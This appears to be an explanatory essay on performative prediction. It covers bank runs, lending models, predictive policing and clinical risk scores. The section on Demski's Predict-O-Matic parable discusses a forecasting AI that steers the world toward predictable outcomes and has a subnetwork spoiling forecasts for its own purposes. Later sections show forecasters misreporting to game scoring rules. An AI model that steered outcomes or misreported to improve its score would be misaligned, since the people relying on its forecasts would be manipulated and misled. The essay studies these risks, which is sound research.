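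Perdomo proves that randomized forecasts can always pass a large class of such checks, however abruptly outcomes respond, and that a learning algorithm can find these forecasts efficiently. Perdomo also shows that forecasts can pass the checks and still explain none of the variation in outcomes, so the old standard of a correct public forecast is low. The standard can still be impossible to meet when the forecast has to be correct given richer information. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a market economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

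### The parable and its argument about training

In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a forecasting system set up to be as accurate as possible ends up interfering with the world. In the excerpts collected in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, stocks rise because the system forecasts that they will, and many people vote according to its predictions. One passage explains Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face forever as a "nice reliable outcome" that keeps prediction error low. In another, part of the network has begun to think strategically. It spoils some forecasts for its own purposes, but the learning algorithm keeps it because it is useful overall.

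The story rests on the fact that training keeps whatever lowers prediction error. Error can fall because the system predicts the world better or because its answers make the world easier to predict, and a score that measures only error cannot be used to tell the two apart. *Steering* means lowering error in the second way. The average squared error of a correct forecast p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at the bank's middle fixed point, 0.5, and 0.09 at the other two, 0.1 and 0.9. If panic made a run slightly more certain and raised the upper fixed point to 0.95, the error there would fall to 0.0475. A system that chose among correct forecasts by their scores would then choose 0.95, which would make a run likely.

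Scores can even favor a forecast that is wrong. At a second bank, the chance of a run is 0.2 + 0.5p, so the only correct forecast is 0.4. When the forecast is p and the actual chance is q, the average squared error is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q),

where the first term is the forecaster's mistake and the second is the unpredictability of the event. Announcing 0.4 gives 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Announcing 0 brings the chance of a run down to 0.2 and gives 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20, which is the lowest error available. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, a forecast that gets the best expected score is almost never a fixed point unless it is at the very edge of the possible range. In their simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly drawn reactions, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities (measured as a straight-line distance). Steering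 and self-fulfilling forecasts are thus different things, and a persistent error in one direction could be a sign of steering.

Whether training produces steering depends on the method. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, analyze a forecaster that learns by gradient steps from each outcome as it arrives. Each step moves the forecast toward what happened and, like the monthly refit at the bridge, takes the outcome as given. At the second bank, runs happen 20 percent of the time when the forecast is 0, so training moves a forecaster that starts there up to 0.4. With the same depositors and scoring rule, a method that tries out different forecasts and keeps the ones with the best scores moves from 0.4 down to 0.

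Demski later wrote in a comment that the training method in the story was meant to be something like basic gradient descent. In the simple form of that method, which Treutlein and Hudson analyze, training tends toward fixed points, so the part of the argument about self-fulfilling answers still holds. But training does not select for the fixed point with the lowest error, and which one it reaches depends on where it starts. The preference for dreadful but reliable outcomes needs another source, such as trial-and-error training or a strategic process formed inside the network. All of this concerns the retraining scale, whereas the editor's repeated question at the first bank changed no parameters.

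### Does the predictor have to know about itself?

John Maxwell (2019) answered the story within days in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*. Maxwell called current learning algorithms "Cartesian dualists", meaning that they look for patterns in data about themselves as they do in any other data. A predictor's model of the world might include a device that makes forecasts, but the model would not identify that device as the predictor itself. Finding a fixed point would take extra machinery. Maxwell compared this to a stock analyst who thinks Acme's shares are overvalued, realizes that publishing this would make investors sell, and so drops the column and looks for one that will still be true after people read it. A plain predictor does not check how its answer would affect the outcome, and it cannot use that answer as an input before producing it.

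The commenter evhub objected that training favors simple models. evhub argued that a predictor that had to model itself to fit its data would contain its prediction process twice, once as the process it runs and once in its model of the world, and that using one copy for both would be simpler. Maxwell replied that the process the predictor runs is not part of the data it has to explain, and the two did not agree.

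Maxwell had offered a prize for a clear account of how a dualist predictor could go wrong, and Bunthut won with an example that doesn't require a merged self-model. In it, the predictor has a crude belief that the metal box on the desk always announces whichever self-fulfilling forecast leads to the most paperclips. A user asks how likely some digital records are to survive for a century. Their survival depends on how hard the user works to protect them, which depends on what the box announces. Less secure records mean more paper and more paperclips, so the predictor concludes that the box will announce the lowest self-fulfilling probability. The predictor gives that number as its answer because a self-fulfilling forecast is correct. Since the box is the predictor, this answer makes its belief about the box true. The example is contrived and doesn't explain where the paperclip belief came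 from, but it shows that a belief can pick out one fixed point among several without the predictor recognizing itself. This can happen at the answer scale, within a single reply.

In his own reply, Demski described a user who often asks the predictor what they are going to do, and who tends to do it if they can see how. The forecasts make the user's behavior a little more regular. The predictor picks up the regularities, especially those that work well as suggestions, and the behavior becomes more regular still. Neither is searching for a fixed point, but Demski held that "the pair of the predict-o-matic and the person" carries out an optimization. This could happen at the session scale, if a frozen model's input includes a record of past days, or at the retraining scale, if the record becomes training data.

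Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, gave a small model of such a loop at the retraining scale. The predictor announces either A or B, each with the probability it assigns to that outcome, and its model includes no effect of the announcements. But B always happens after it announces B, while A happens 99 percent of the time after it announces A. If it announces B in a share f of rounds, B happens in a share f + 0.01(1 − f), so the next fit raises the share slightly. When each fit uses only a large batch of the latest rounds, a predictor that starts with B at 10 percent reaches 67 percent after 100 fits and 99 percent after 500.

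This comes closer than the bridge did to pursuit, in the sense of changes chosen for their effects. An answer's share grows here partly because announcing it makes it happen, which is roughly what Wright's condition requires. But a small change to the numbers shows how weak the effect is. If B comes true only 98 percent of the time after the predictor announces it, and A happens otherwise, the shares settle at one third B and two thirds A. The loop favors the more self-fulfilling answer but never eliminates the other. A system that chose its announcements for accuracy would announce A every time and be right in 99 percent of rounds.

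Demski added that a predictor may anticipate the process, at least in part, and "jump ahead". At the first bank, a model that predicts the series 0.40, 0.30, 0.10 can give 0.10 on the first morning. The search for a fixed point then happens inside the predictor's computation instead of in the world, although Demski expected it to be less dependable than a deliberate search. An observer sees one answer instead of several rounds at the session scale, and the log contains only a correct forecast. Maxwell accepted that this could happen, and hoped that a detailed enough forecast would describe the whole process and give people a chance to avoid a result they did not want.

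### What freezing the model settles

Much of the disagreement was about training. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, argued that if developers have the predictor forecast the real future and score it on what follows, training will select models that find fixed points. This claim may need amending, since the second bank example shows that trial and error can also select forecasts that are wrong. But if developers train the predictor only on data it cannot affect and then freeze it, Finnveden agreed with Maxwell that it probably won't behave this way. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains why in the case of language models trained on historical text. Their predictions never influenced that text, so training never rewarded them for taking their influence into account. How they behave once people act on their answers depends on how they generalize.

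This reply works against the claim that training on accuracy produces steering, which is a claim about the retraining scale. It does not address the loop at the session scale, since the AI at the first bank was frozen throughout and its forecasts still rose from 0.55 to 0.90. It also does not rule out jumping ahead. A frozen model trained on enough history may have learned how published forecasts affect depositors, and an operator can explicitly ask it for a number that will still be right after publication.

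Asked that way, the model can give any of three correct numbers, and accuracy alone does not determine which. *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that even a predictor that maximizes accuracy only on the current question would have an incentive to prefer a fixed point whose outcome is stable and likely. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) treats the choice among correct answers as the real danger, because a capable system could learn to use it. It does not object to the influence itself, since people consult oracles in order to act on the answers.

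Heitzig proposes having the oracle report a set of probabilities fixed by a rule, so that it has nothing to choose. In simple cases, the set is an interval from the probability without a forecast to the fixed point that repeated asking would reach from there. This applies when a higher forecast never lowers the actual probability and announcing a range never provokes a reaction outside the reactions to the single numbers in it. If the chance of a run at the first bank would be 0.45 without a forecast, the oracle reports "between 0.10 and 0.45". If it would be 0.55, the oracle reports "between 0.55 and 0.90". A small difference in the depositors' mood before anyone asks still determines which report they read.

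## A lending model retrained on the borrowers it has influenced

The bank-run forecaster answered one question about one event. A bank's lending model scores thousands of applicants, and analysts refit it as the loans come due. The scores affect repayment because the bank charges higher interest to applicants rated likely to default, which makes their loans harder to repay. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) opens with this example. The paper brought forecasts that alter outcomes into the mathematics of machine learning.

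They describe a model by its parameters θ. A *distribution map* assigns to each θ the data (applicants and their repayments) that the bank will see after using that model. Write Risk(θ, φ) for the average loss of model θ on the data that result from using model φ. The other definitions follow:

- The *performative risk* of a model is Risk(θ, θ), its average loss on the data that its own use produces.
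- *Repeated risk minimization*, or retraining, replaces the current model φ with the θ that makes Risk(θ, φ) smallest.
- A *stable point* is a model that this step leaves unchanged.
- A *performative optimum* is a model with the lowest performative risk of all.

The paper's small example about a biased coin also works for borrowers. Half of the applicants hold many credit cards (X = +1) and half hold few (X = −1). The model forecasts a default probability of 1/2 + θX, and the actual probability is 1/2 + (0.1 + 0.3θ)X. The 0.1 is a difference between the groups that exists without any scores, and the 0.3 is the strength of the reaction to the scores. The loss is the squared error. An average default rate of one half is unrealistically high for a bank, but it keeps the arithmetic short.

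If the bank starts with θ = 0, it forecasts a 50 percent default rate for everyone. In fact, 60 percent of the many-card group and 40 percent of the others default, so the first refit gives θ = 0.1. The bank now charges the many-card group more and the others less, and the default rates move to 63 and 37 percent. The next two refits give θ = 0.13 and 0.139, and θ settles at 0.1/(1 − 0.3) = 0.143. At that value, the bank's forecast for people with many cards matches their actual default rate of 64.3 percent.

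### Why the refits settle

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if the world reacts weakly enough. Their theorem uses three numbers. The sensitivity ε bounds how far the data move when the parameters move by one unit. The smoothness β bounds how much the slope of the loss changes when a data point moves by one unit. The curvature γ is the least amount by which the loss bends upward around its minimum. If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable point, and retraining approaches it from any start:

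distance after k rounds ≤ (εβ/γ)^k × distance at the start.

The average loss is like a bowl with the best-fitting model at the bottom. When the bank changes its model, the data move by at most ε times the size of the change. This tilts the bowl by at most β times the shift in the data, and the bottom moves by at most the tilt divided by γ, the bowl's curvature. If two banks start with different models, each refit therefore multiplies the gap between the models by at most εβ/γ. When this factor is below 1, repeated refitting brings every starting model to the same stable point. In the example β/γ is 1, so each refit leaves 30 percent of the distance to that point: 0.143, then 0.043, then 0.013.

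The argument fails if the loss has no curvature, because a slight change in the data can then move the best model from one extreme to the other. Perdomo and colleagues give a loss of this kind for which retraining jumps between two extreme models forever, however weakly the data react to the model. The argument can also fail if a small change in the model makes the data change abruptly. Such jumps are common because institutions act on cutoffs. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites public schools in Wisconsin, where a student's chance of graduating jumps at the score below which the school steps in to help.

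The theorem excludes neural networks, whose loss is not bowl-shaped in their parameters, but later work has relaxed some of its conditions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) assumes that the world reacts to a model's predictions instead of its parameters, which is also more realistic, since borrowers never see the parameters. It shows that retrained neural networks can settle at or near a stable point, under a stricter limit on how the data may shift. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that the rate in the original theorem is the best possible guarantee for refits that use only the latest data. It also shows that refitting to older data as well can settle in cases where the usual method may not. For example, if borrowers reacted against their scores so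 strongly that the 0.3 became −1.1, monthly refits would swing around the stable point by 10 percent more each time, while refits to the last two months together would settle.

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a simulated lender with data on 18,357 real people, about 45 percent of whom had defaulted. The model used ten features. Applicants could alter three of them, including the number of open credit lines, to get a better score, and ε set how easily they could do so. Unlike in the worked example, the scores changed applicants' features but not whether they defaulted. The models stopped changing after a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. Only one of the values of ε tried, 0.01, met the theorem's condition. A variant that took a single small step per round also stopped changing when ε was small, although none of its settings met the condition of its own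 theorem. The theorems' conditions are therefore stricter than was necessary in this simulation.

The applicants in this simulation followed a formula, as in most of the literature. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, know of no real dataset that records how a population responds to a range of models. Collecting one would require deploying every model, which could be very expensive or even unethical. The theorems assume that people react in a certain way, and nobody has yet measured whether borrowers react that way.

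### Learning and steering

At the stable point the bank's forecasts are exactly right, but its error is not as low as it could be. Once borrowers have reacted, the average squared error in the example is

0.25 − 0.2θ + 0.4θ².

The expected squared error is 0.2296 at the stable point and reaches its minimum, 0.225, at the performative optimum, θ = 0.1/(1 − 2 × 0.3) = 0.25. There, the bank forecasts that 75 percent of people with many cards will default, but 67.5 percent do, which adds 0.0056 to the squared error. However, the higher interest rates have raised the group's default rate from 64.3 to 67.5 percent. Because the new rate is further from 50 percent, defaults are more predictable, and the error due to unpredictability falls from 0.2296 to 0.2194. This reduction more than offsets the error from the false forecast.

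Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two effects with an identity. If φ is the current model and θ a possible replacement, then

Risk(θ, θ) = Risk(θ, φ) + [Risk(θ, θ) − Risk(θ, φ)].

Risk(θ, φ) measures *learning*, how well the replacement fits people as they are now. The bracket measures *steering*, the change in error caused by changing the people. Suppose the bank moves from 0.143 to 0.25. The learning term is 0.2411, worse than the current 0.2296, because the new scores overstate the risk of today's borrowers. The steering term is −0.0161, which more than offsets that increase.

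Steering can also lead a model to understate risk. Suppose the bank responds to high scores with debt counselling instead of high interest, so that the 0.3 becomes −0.3. Retraining then settles at 0.077, where the forecast and the default rate for the many-card group are both 57.7 percent. At the performative optimum of 0.0625, the forecast is 56.3 percent and the default rate is 58.1 percent. Counselling makes these borrowers' defaults harder to predict because it moves their chance of default closer to 50 percent. The model with the lowest error therefore understates their risk, so they get less counselling.

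The distinction hardly matters if a model has little influence. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for a strongly convex loss, every stable point lies within a distance proportional to ε of every performative optimum. With a reaction of 0.03 instead of 0.3, the two points in the example are 0.103 and 0.106, so an outsider would struggle to tell from the final model which one the bank had been approaching. The owner of a highly influential model also has more to gain. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that firms with high "performative power" can use their models to steer people toward outcomes more profitable for the firm.

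### What the refits respond to

Like the refits at the bridge, the lender's refits pass a loose version of the adaptation test, because they settle at 0.111 instead of 0.143 when the reaction weakens from 0.3 to 0.1. But retraining tracks the stable point, whereas a system that adapted to reduce its own error would track the optimum, which moves from 0.25 to 0.125.

A case with two stable points makes this clearer. Suppose the bank raises interest rates for people with scores of at least 70 percent, lowers them for people with scores of at most 30 percent, and leaves everyone else's unchanged. If the scores stay inside these cutoffs, the two groups default at rates of 60 and 40 percent. If the scores reach the cutoffs, the default rates become 80 and 20 percent. Both θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.3 are then stable. The average error is 0.24 at 0.1 and 0.16 at 0.3, but a bank that starts at zero refits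 to 0.1 and stays there. A bank that starts at 0.25 ends up at 0.3, also without having compared the two stable points.

The first bank has no reason in its data to look for a better model, because its current one is the best possible fit to the borrowers it sees. This is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that an analyst can check whether a model is stable using only the data that the model itself produces, but checking whether it is optimal requires knowing how every other model would perform on the data that model would produce.

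Some of the language in this field, such as the title of Hardt's *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), suggests more purpose than the mathematics contains. The paper studies what happens when a model's influence is strong. If the reaction in the example were 1.2, successive refits would give θ values of 0.1, 0.22 and 0.364, and then forecasts of 100 percent for one group and 0 percent for the other, which would come true. Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can prevent this runaway. If the bank penalizes scores for departing from one half as heavily as it penalizes errors, each refit is half as large as it would have been, and θ settles at 0.125. The forecast for the many-card group is then 62.5 percent, below the actual default rate of 75 percent.

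The "stable signal" in Hardt's title is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, which here is the original difference of 0.1. The penalized refits settle at a multiple of this signal, as the marble settles in the bowl, because each refit adds the same 0.1 while the penalty shrinks what earlier models contributed.

### Adding a search

The loop does search for the performative optimum if someone adds a procedure that compares models by what happens after their release. The simplest such procedure is a trial deployment. Suppose the bank uses θ = 0.14 until borrowers have reacted, then does the same with θ = 0.16. The errors are 0.2298 and 0.2282, so the bank keeps 0.16 and tries a higher value next. The search ends near θ = 0.25, where a change in either direction no longer lowers the error.

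An ordinary refit to the data from the trial of θ = 0.16 would have undone the improvement by returning θ = 0.148, the best fit to those borrowers. The search, like the city's contest between versions of its bridge program, keeps a model *because* of the error that followed its release. The search therefore meets Wright's condition. Its goal is low error, and riskier borrowers are a means to that goal.

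A bank that tries only small changes can get stuck. With the cutoffs at 70 and 30 percent, a bank at 0.1 would find that 0.09 and 0.11 both do worse, and would stay there. It has to try distant models as well, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe how methods for bandit problems can guide this. After each deployment, the bank can calculate how any other model would have done on the same borrowers, whereas a gambler learns only the payout of the arm just pulled. The bank is uncertain only about how those borrowers would have changed. Suppose it knows that the reaction is never stronger than 0.3. At the stable point in the original example, it can calculate that forecasts of 100 and 0 percent would have had an error of 0.357 on the current borrowers. The reaction could lower this to 0.25 at best, which is still worse than 0.2296, so the bank can discard that model without deploying it.

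Researchers judge such methods by their regret, which has two definitions. *Ordinary regret* compares the bank's losses with those of the best single model on the same borrowers. *Performative regret* compares the bank's losses with those the best model would have had on the borrowers that model would have produced. A bank that stays at 0.143 has an ordinary regret of zero, but its performative regret grows by 0.0046 a month.

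Farina and Perdomo prove that any learner whose average ordinary regret shrinks to zero reaches stability, however people react and even if the data depend on the whole history of earlier models. The stable object is a random mixture of the models the learner has used. A single stable model may not exist, and even where one does, Anagnostides and colleagues have shown that finding it can be PPAD-complete, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Farina and Perdomo argue that their result explains why common methods such as gradient descent prevent runaway loops. But because ordinary regret compares all models on the same borrowers, a learner can drive it to zero without ever looking for borrowers who are easier to predict.

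The strength of the reaction can also be calculated without trials, from two successive refits, as Hardt shows. In the example, θ rises by 0.1 and then by 0.03, and 0.03/0.1 = 0.3. Hardt uses this ratio to jump straight to the stable point, but an analyst who knows both 0.1 and 0.3 can also calculate the performative optimum. The record of an ordinary retraining loop can thus contain everything needed for steering, provided the reaction is linear and doesn't drift over time. The analyst divides by 1 − 0.3 to get the stable point or by 1 − 0.6 to get the performative optimum, and this choice determines which of the two the bank pursues from then on.

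### Paying a forecaster for accuracy

Steering can also arise without refits if a forecaster understands the reaction to its forecasts and wants a good score. A *proper scoring rule* gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting its true belief. Squared error, where lower is better, is one example. The guarantee assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956 and that most later work has kept it.

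When forecasts do affect outcomes, the size of the distortion under squared error is easy to calculate. Let p be the forecast, q the actual probability and s the amount by which q rises for each unit of p. Setting the derivative of the expected error to zero gives

p − q = s × (p − 1/2).

For the many-card group, this is 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075, the gap between 75 and 67.5 percent. A forecaster who exaggerates gains most from people whose chances are already far from even.

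One could try to repair the scoring rule. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasts and finds a simple class of rules that discourage manipulation. Oesterheld and colleagues allow much more general reactions. For two possible outcomes, they construct rules under which the best-scoring forecast is arbitrarily close to a fixed point, if the strength of the reaction has a known limit. But these rules penalize the same mistake very unevenly across probabilities. To keep the distance between forecast and truth below 0.01 with a reaction of 0.3, their formula penalizes a small mistake near a probability of 2/3 about 34 times as heavily as the same mistake near 1/2. Reducing the allowed distance to 0.001 raises the ratio above a thousand trillion. They prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect, and that for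 three or more outcomes no proper rule can achieve arbitrary accuracy.

Even a perfect repair of this kind would leave the forecaster a choice when there are several fixed points. The rules for two outcomes favor either the highest or the lowest of them, so a nearly honest forecaster still has a reason to prefer one future over another. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore see an advantage in retraining, which does not optimize the choice of fixed point for anything.

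Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest another remedy: the bank could forecast the default risk at each interest rate, so that the forecast no longer has to anticipate which rate the bank will charge. (Applicants could still alter their features to look safer.) But if the bank then sets the rate by these forecasts, a forecaster can lower its expected error by misreporting. Suppose that a borrower would default with probability 0.55 at the low rate and 0.75 at the high rate. Honest forecasts lead the bank to pick the low rate, with an expected squared error of 0.2475. A forecaster who reports the high-rate risk accurately but claims that the low-rate risk is 0.95 gets the bank to pick the high rate, which reduces the expected error to 0.1875. Because the bank doesn't charge the low rate, it never tests the false claim. Oesterheld and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Othman and Sandholm that proper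 scoring rules can reward misreporting in decisions of this kind.

### Borrowers who react slowly

So far, we have assumed that borrowers react fully to each model before the next refit. In practice, applicants can take years to learn how a lender's model treats them. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) replaces the distribution map with a *transition map*, in which the next population depends on both the current model and the current population. The equilibrium is a *stable pair*, made up of a population that no longer changes under the model and a model that fits this population best.

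Memory in the population makes it harder to guarantee that retraining settles. The condition ε < γ/β becomes ε < 1/(1 + β/γ), which halves the permitted sensitivity when β and γ are equal. Brown and colleagues show that the stricter condition is necessary with an example in which the next outcome is 1 plus ε times the sum of the current outcome and the forecast. Since a refit sets the forecast equal to the current outcome, the gap between successive forecasts is multiplied by 2ε each round, so it grows whenever ε is above one half.

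Brown and colleagues also reran the loan simulation with three groups of applicants, one reacting to the current model, one to the previous model and one to the model before that. At a medium strength of reaction, the quickest group received 2.37 percent more favorable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds. When the lender waited for all groups to catch up before each retraining, the difference was 2.09 percent. Both differences later disappeared. Waiting meant retraining less often but took more time overall, and neither schedule was clearly fairer. Brown and colleagues remark that retraining only "exploits" and never "explores", which is still true when the population reacts more slowly.

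When borrowers react slowly, a bank that does explore may need longer trials to detect an improvement. Suppose that in the worked example only half of the remaining reaction takes place each month. Ordinary retraining still ends at 0.143, but it closes 35 percent of the gap each month instead of 70. The bank settles there with an error of 0.2296, then tries the performative optimum. In the first month the error rises to 0.2330, because the new scores exaggerate the risk of borrowers who have barely changed. It falls to 0.2290 in the second month and 0.2270 in the third, and continues toward 0.225.

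If the bank judges the new model after one month, it will reject the model. If it searched using one-month trials, each started after borrowers had settled, it would still steer them a little, because part of their reaction arrives within the month, and it would stop at θ = 0.182. Longer trials would move the end point closer to 0.25. The loss function is the same throughout, and how far the bank pushes its borrowers depends on how long it waits before comparing results.

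## A patrol forecaster and a clinical risk score: feedback without a goal

A lender learns whether each of its borrowers repays, but a police department learns of a crime only if someone reports it or an officer finds it, and officers find crimes only where they patrol. If the department forecasts crime from its own records and patrols where the forecasts are highest, the forecasts affect which crimes it records next.

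According to *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a review by the think tank R Street Institute, PredPol became the most widely used program of this kind in the United States. It divided a city into squares about 500 feet across and borrowed a model of earthquake aftershocks, so each recorded crime temporarily raised the forecast for its square. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats an explanation that the model suits earthquakes better than crime because "you have seismographs everywhere", so an earthquake is recorded wherever it happens.

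### An urn that sends out patrols

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models the loop as draws from an urn of balls. A department has one officer and two neighborhoods, North and South. Each ball represents a recorded crime and is labeled with its neighborhood. Every morning the department draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the officer to that neighborhood. If the officer finds a crime there, the department adds another ball with the same label. The share of balls labeled North is therefore both the forecast of where crime happens and the probability that the next patrol goes to North.

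Suppose the urn starts with one ball of each kind, and a patrol finds one crime wherever it goes. The first patrol goes north with probability 1/2. If it does, the urn then holds two northern balls and one southern, so the second patrol goes north with probability 2/3. If that one also goes north, the third does so with probability 3/4. The probability of three northern patrols in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, twice the probability of three heads from a fair coin. After those three patrols, the records contain four crimes in the North and one in the South, although the neighborhoods are identical, and the next patrol goes north with probability 4/5.

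With equal crime rates, the northern share eventually settles at a level determined by early luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each kind, every final split is equally likely, so there is a one in five chance that one neighborhood gets more than 90 percent of the patrols. Starting with more balls reduces the role of luck but preserves any bias in the old records. If the urn starts with 20 northern balls and 10 southern ones, the expected northern share stays at two thirds.

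When crime rates differ, the neighborhood with more crime ends up with nearly all the patrols. Suppose a patrol finds a crime on 60 percent of its days in the North and 30 percent in the South, so that the North has two thirds of the crime. If the urn starts with ten balls of each kind and patrols find crimes at exactly these average rates, it will hold 1,000 northern and 100 southern balls after about 1,950 days. The North then gets 91 percent of the patrols, and its share keeps rising toward 100 percent.

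Crimes reported by residents enter the records no matter where the officer is. Ensign and colleagues found that such reports weaken the runaway effect but cannot remove it. If reports in the example add 0.24 northern and 0.12 southern balls a day, in proportion to the true rates, the northern share settles at 80 percent, well above its true value of two thirds.

Their correction discounts crimes that officers discover in places they visit often. The department can keep each discovered crime with a probability equal to the *other* neighborhood's share of the balls. When 80 percent of patrols go north, they find 0.48 crimes a day there and 0.06 in the South, a ratio of eight to one. Keeping 20 percent of the northern discoveries and 80 percent of the southern ones leaves 0.096 and 0.048, the true ratio of two to one. The northern share then falls until it reaches two thirds.

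### What happened in simulated and real cities

In a 2016 simulation, Lum and Isaac applied a PredPol-style algorithm to drug-arrest records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have concentrated patrols in predominantly Black neighborhoods, where the police had made most of their earlier arrests.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 simulation by Chapman and colleagues that was closer to the urn with equal crime rates. Chapman and colleagues spread artificial crimes evenly at random, and each day sent police to the ten regions that the PredPol model ranked highest. After 48 days, clear hot spots had formed. When they removed the feedback, none did. They attributed the hot spots to the model's assumptions, but Semsar and colleagues point out that a department with enough police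 for only ten regions has to leave the others unpatrolled even if the model ranks all regions equally.

Semsar and colleagues ran a 300-day simulation on real crime records from Baltimore. They compared PredPol with ordinary hot spot policing, which maps where recorded crime is densest. Patrols became more concentrated under both methods. On average, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of eight settings, and in five of them it had the smallest gap in police presence between Black and White neighborhoods. In some settings with records of all crime types, the feedback moved patrols toward White neighborhoods, the opposite of what the Oakland study had led people to expect. The direction of the feedback evidently depends on the records and the city.

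The direction of the feedback also depends on the type of crime. In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) used a change in one large American jurisdiction's PredPol settings to compare squares that officers were told to patrol with similar squares that the program flagged but did not show them. Serious property and violent crime fell by about three incidents per 1,000 flagged squares, and there were signs that recorded traffic incidents rose. If patrols deter burglary, a burglary forecast leads to fewer recorded burglaries, which lowers the next forecast, so the loop corrects itself. The loop reinforces itself for offenses that are recorded mostly because an officer is present. Jabri also found that the patrols widened racial disparities in arrests for traffic incidents and serious violent crime.

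*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports an earlier randomized trial in Los Angeles, which found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between days when the algorithm chose the hot spots and days when human analysts did. As Semsar and colleagues note, the trial did not examine how patrols concentrate after long use, so it is weak evidence against a runaway loop.

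Sometimes there was hardly a feedback loop. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) examined 23,631 forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100 matched a crime later reported to the police. Officers visited only 129 of the predicted locations, and officials said those visits were coincidences. Since officers weren't following the forecasts, the forecasts could not have shaped the records much.

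Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, and Santa Cruz banned predictive policing that year, followed by Oakland in 2021. The company, renamed Geolitica, shut down at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which took over its customers, told The Markup that it had not bought any of the crime prediction code. According to R Street Institute, standalone predictive policing had largely receded in the United States by July 2026, though some companies include prediction in broader police software. Amnesty International UK reported in 2025 that almost three quarters of British police forces used crime-prediction tools.

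A department in such a loop may have no reason to suspect it. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, imagine a software bug that makes a city's hot spot forecasts random. One police captain sends extra officers to the forecast locations, where they record more crime, so the forecasts look good at the end of the month. A second captain uses the same forecasts only to share out the hardest shifts, without changing how heavily officers patrol any area, finds that the forecasts don't match the records, and starts looking for the fault. King and Mertens call the first captain's mistakes "errors without error signals".

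### A survival forecast that makes itself true

Hospitals have a similar gap in their data. If doctors withhold a treatment because a patient's forecast is poor, they never see how that patient would have done with it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with a certain end-stage cancer. The hospital wants to treat fewer people because of the side effects, so it builds a model that forecasts six-month survival from the tumor's growth rate and gives radiotherapy only to patients with good forecasts. But fast-growing tumors, which lead to poor forecasts, respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones.

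Suppose half of the patients have slow-growing tumors and half have fast-growing ones. With treatment, 70 percent of the slow-growing group and 50 percent of the fast-growing group survive six months, and the model forecasts exactly these numbers. Doctors now treat only patients with a forecast above 65 percent. Survival stays at 70 percent in the slow-growing group but drops to 30 percent in the fast-growing group.

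The usual check on such a model is its *discrimination*, or how well it ranks patients. The standard measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. The AUC rose from 0.60 before the hospital used the model to 0.70 afterward because the patients the model ranked low now die more often.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this can happen in a simple setting with two kinds of patient. Before the model arrives, doctors treat everyone or no one. Afterward they treat only patients whose forecast is above a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment raises the chance of the forecast outcome for both kinds, the AUC cannot fall. The new rule does harm if doctors stop treating patients who benefit from the treatment or start treating patients who are hurt by it.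 Neither condition depends on the model's accuracy on past patients, so a model with a good record can still do harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues used no patient data, but in their numerical experiments, harmful rules sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects.

A treatment rule that helps patients can make the model behind it look worse. Suppose a model forecasts a 30 percent risk of heart attack for one group and 10 percent for another, at a time when nobody is receiving preventive drugs. Doctors then give the drugs to everyone whose forecast is above 20 percent, which halves the first group's risk to 15 percent. The model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56, and a hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw the model.

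A second check, *calibration*, tests whether about half of the patients with a 50 percent forecast survive. In the radiotherapy example, only 30 percent of those patients survive, so the check would have revealed a change. It would not have shown whether the change was good, since the successful heart model also fails it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model calibrated both before and after deployment has made no difference to outcomes. Doctors either treat the same patients as before or have changed the treatment only where it has no effect.

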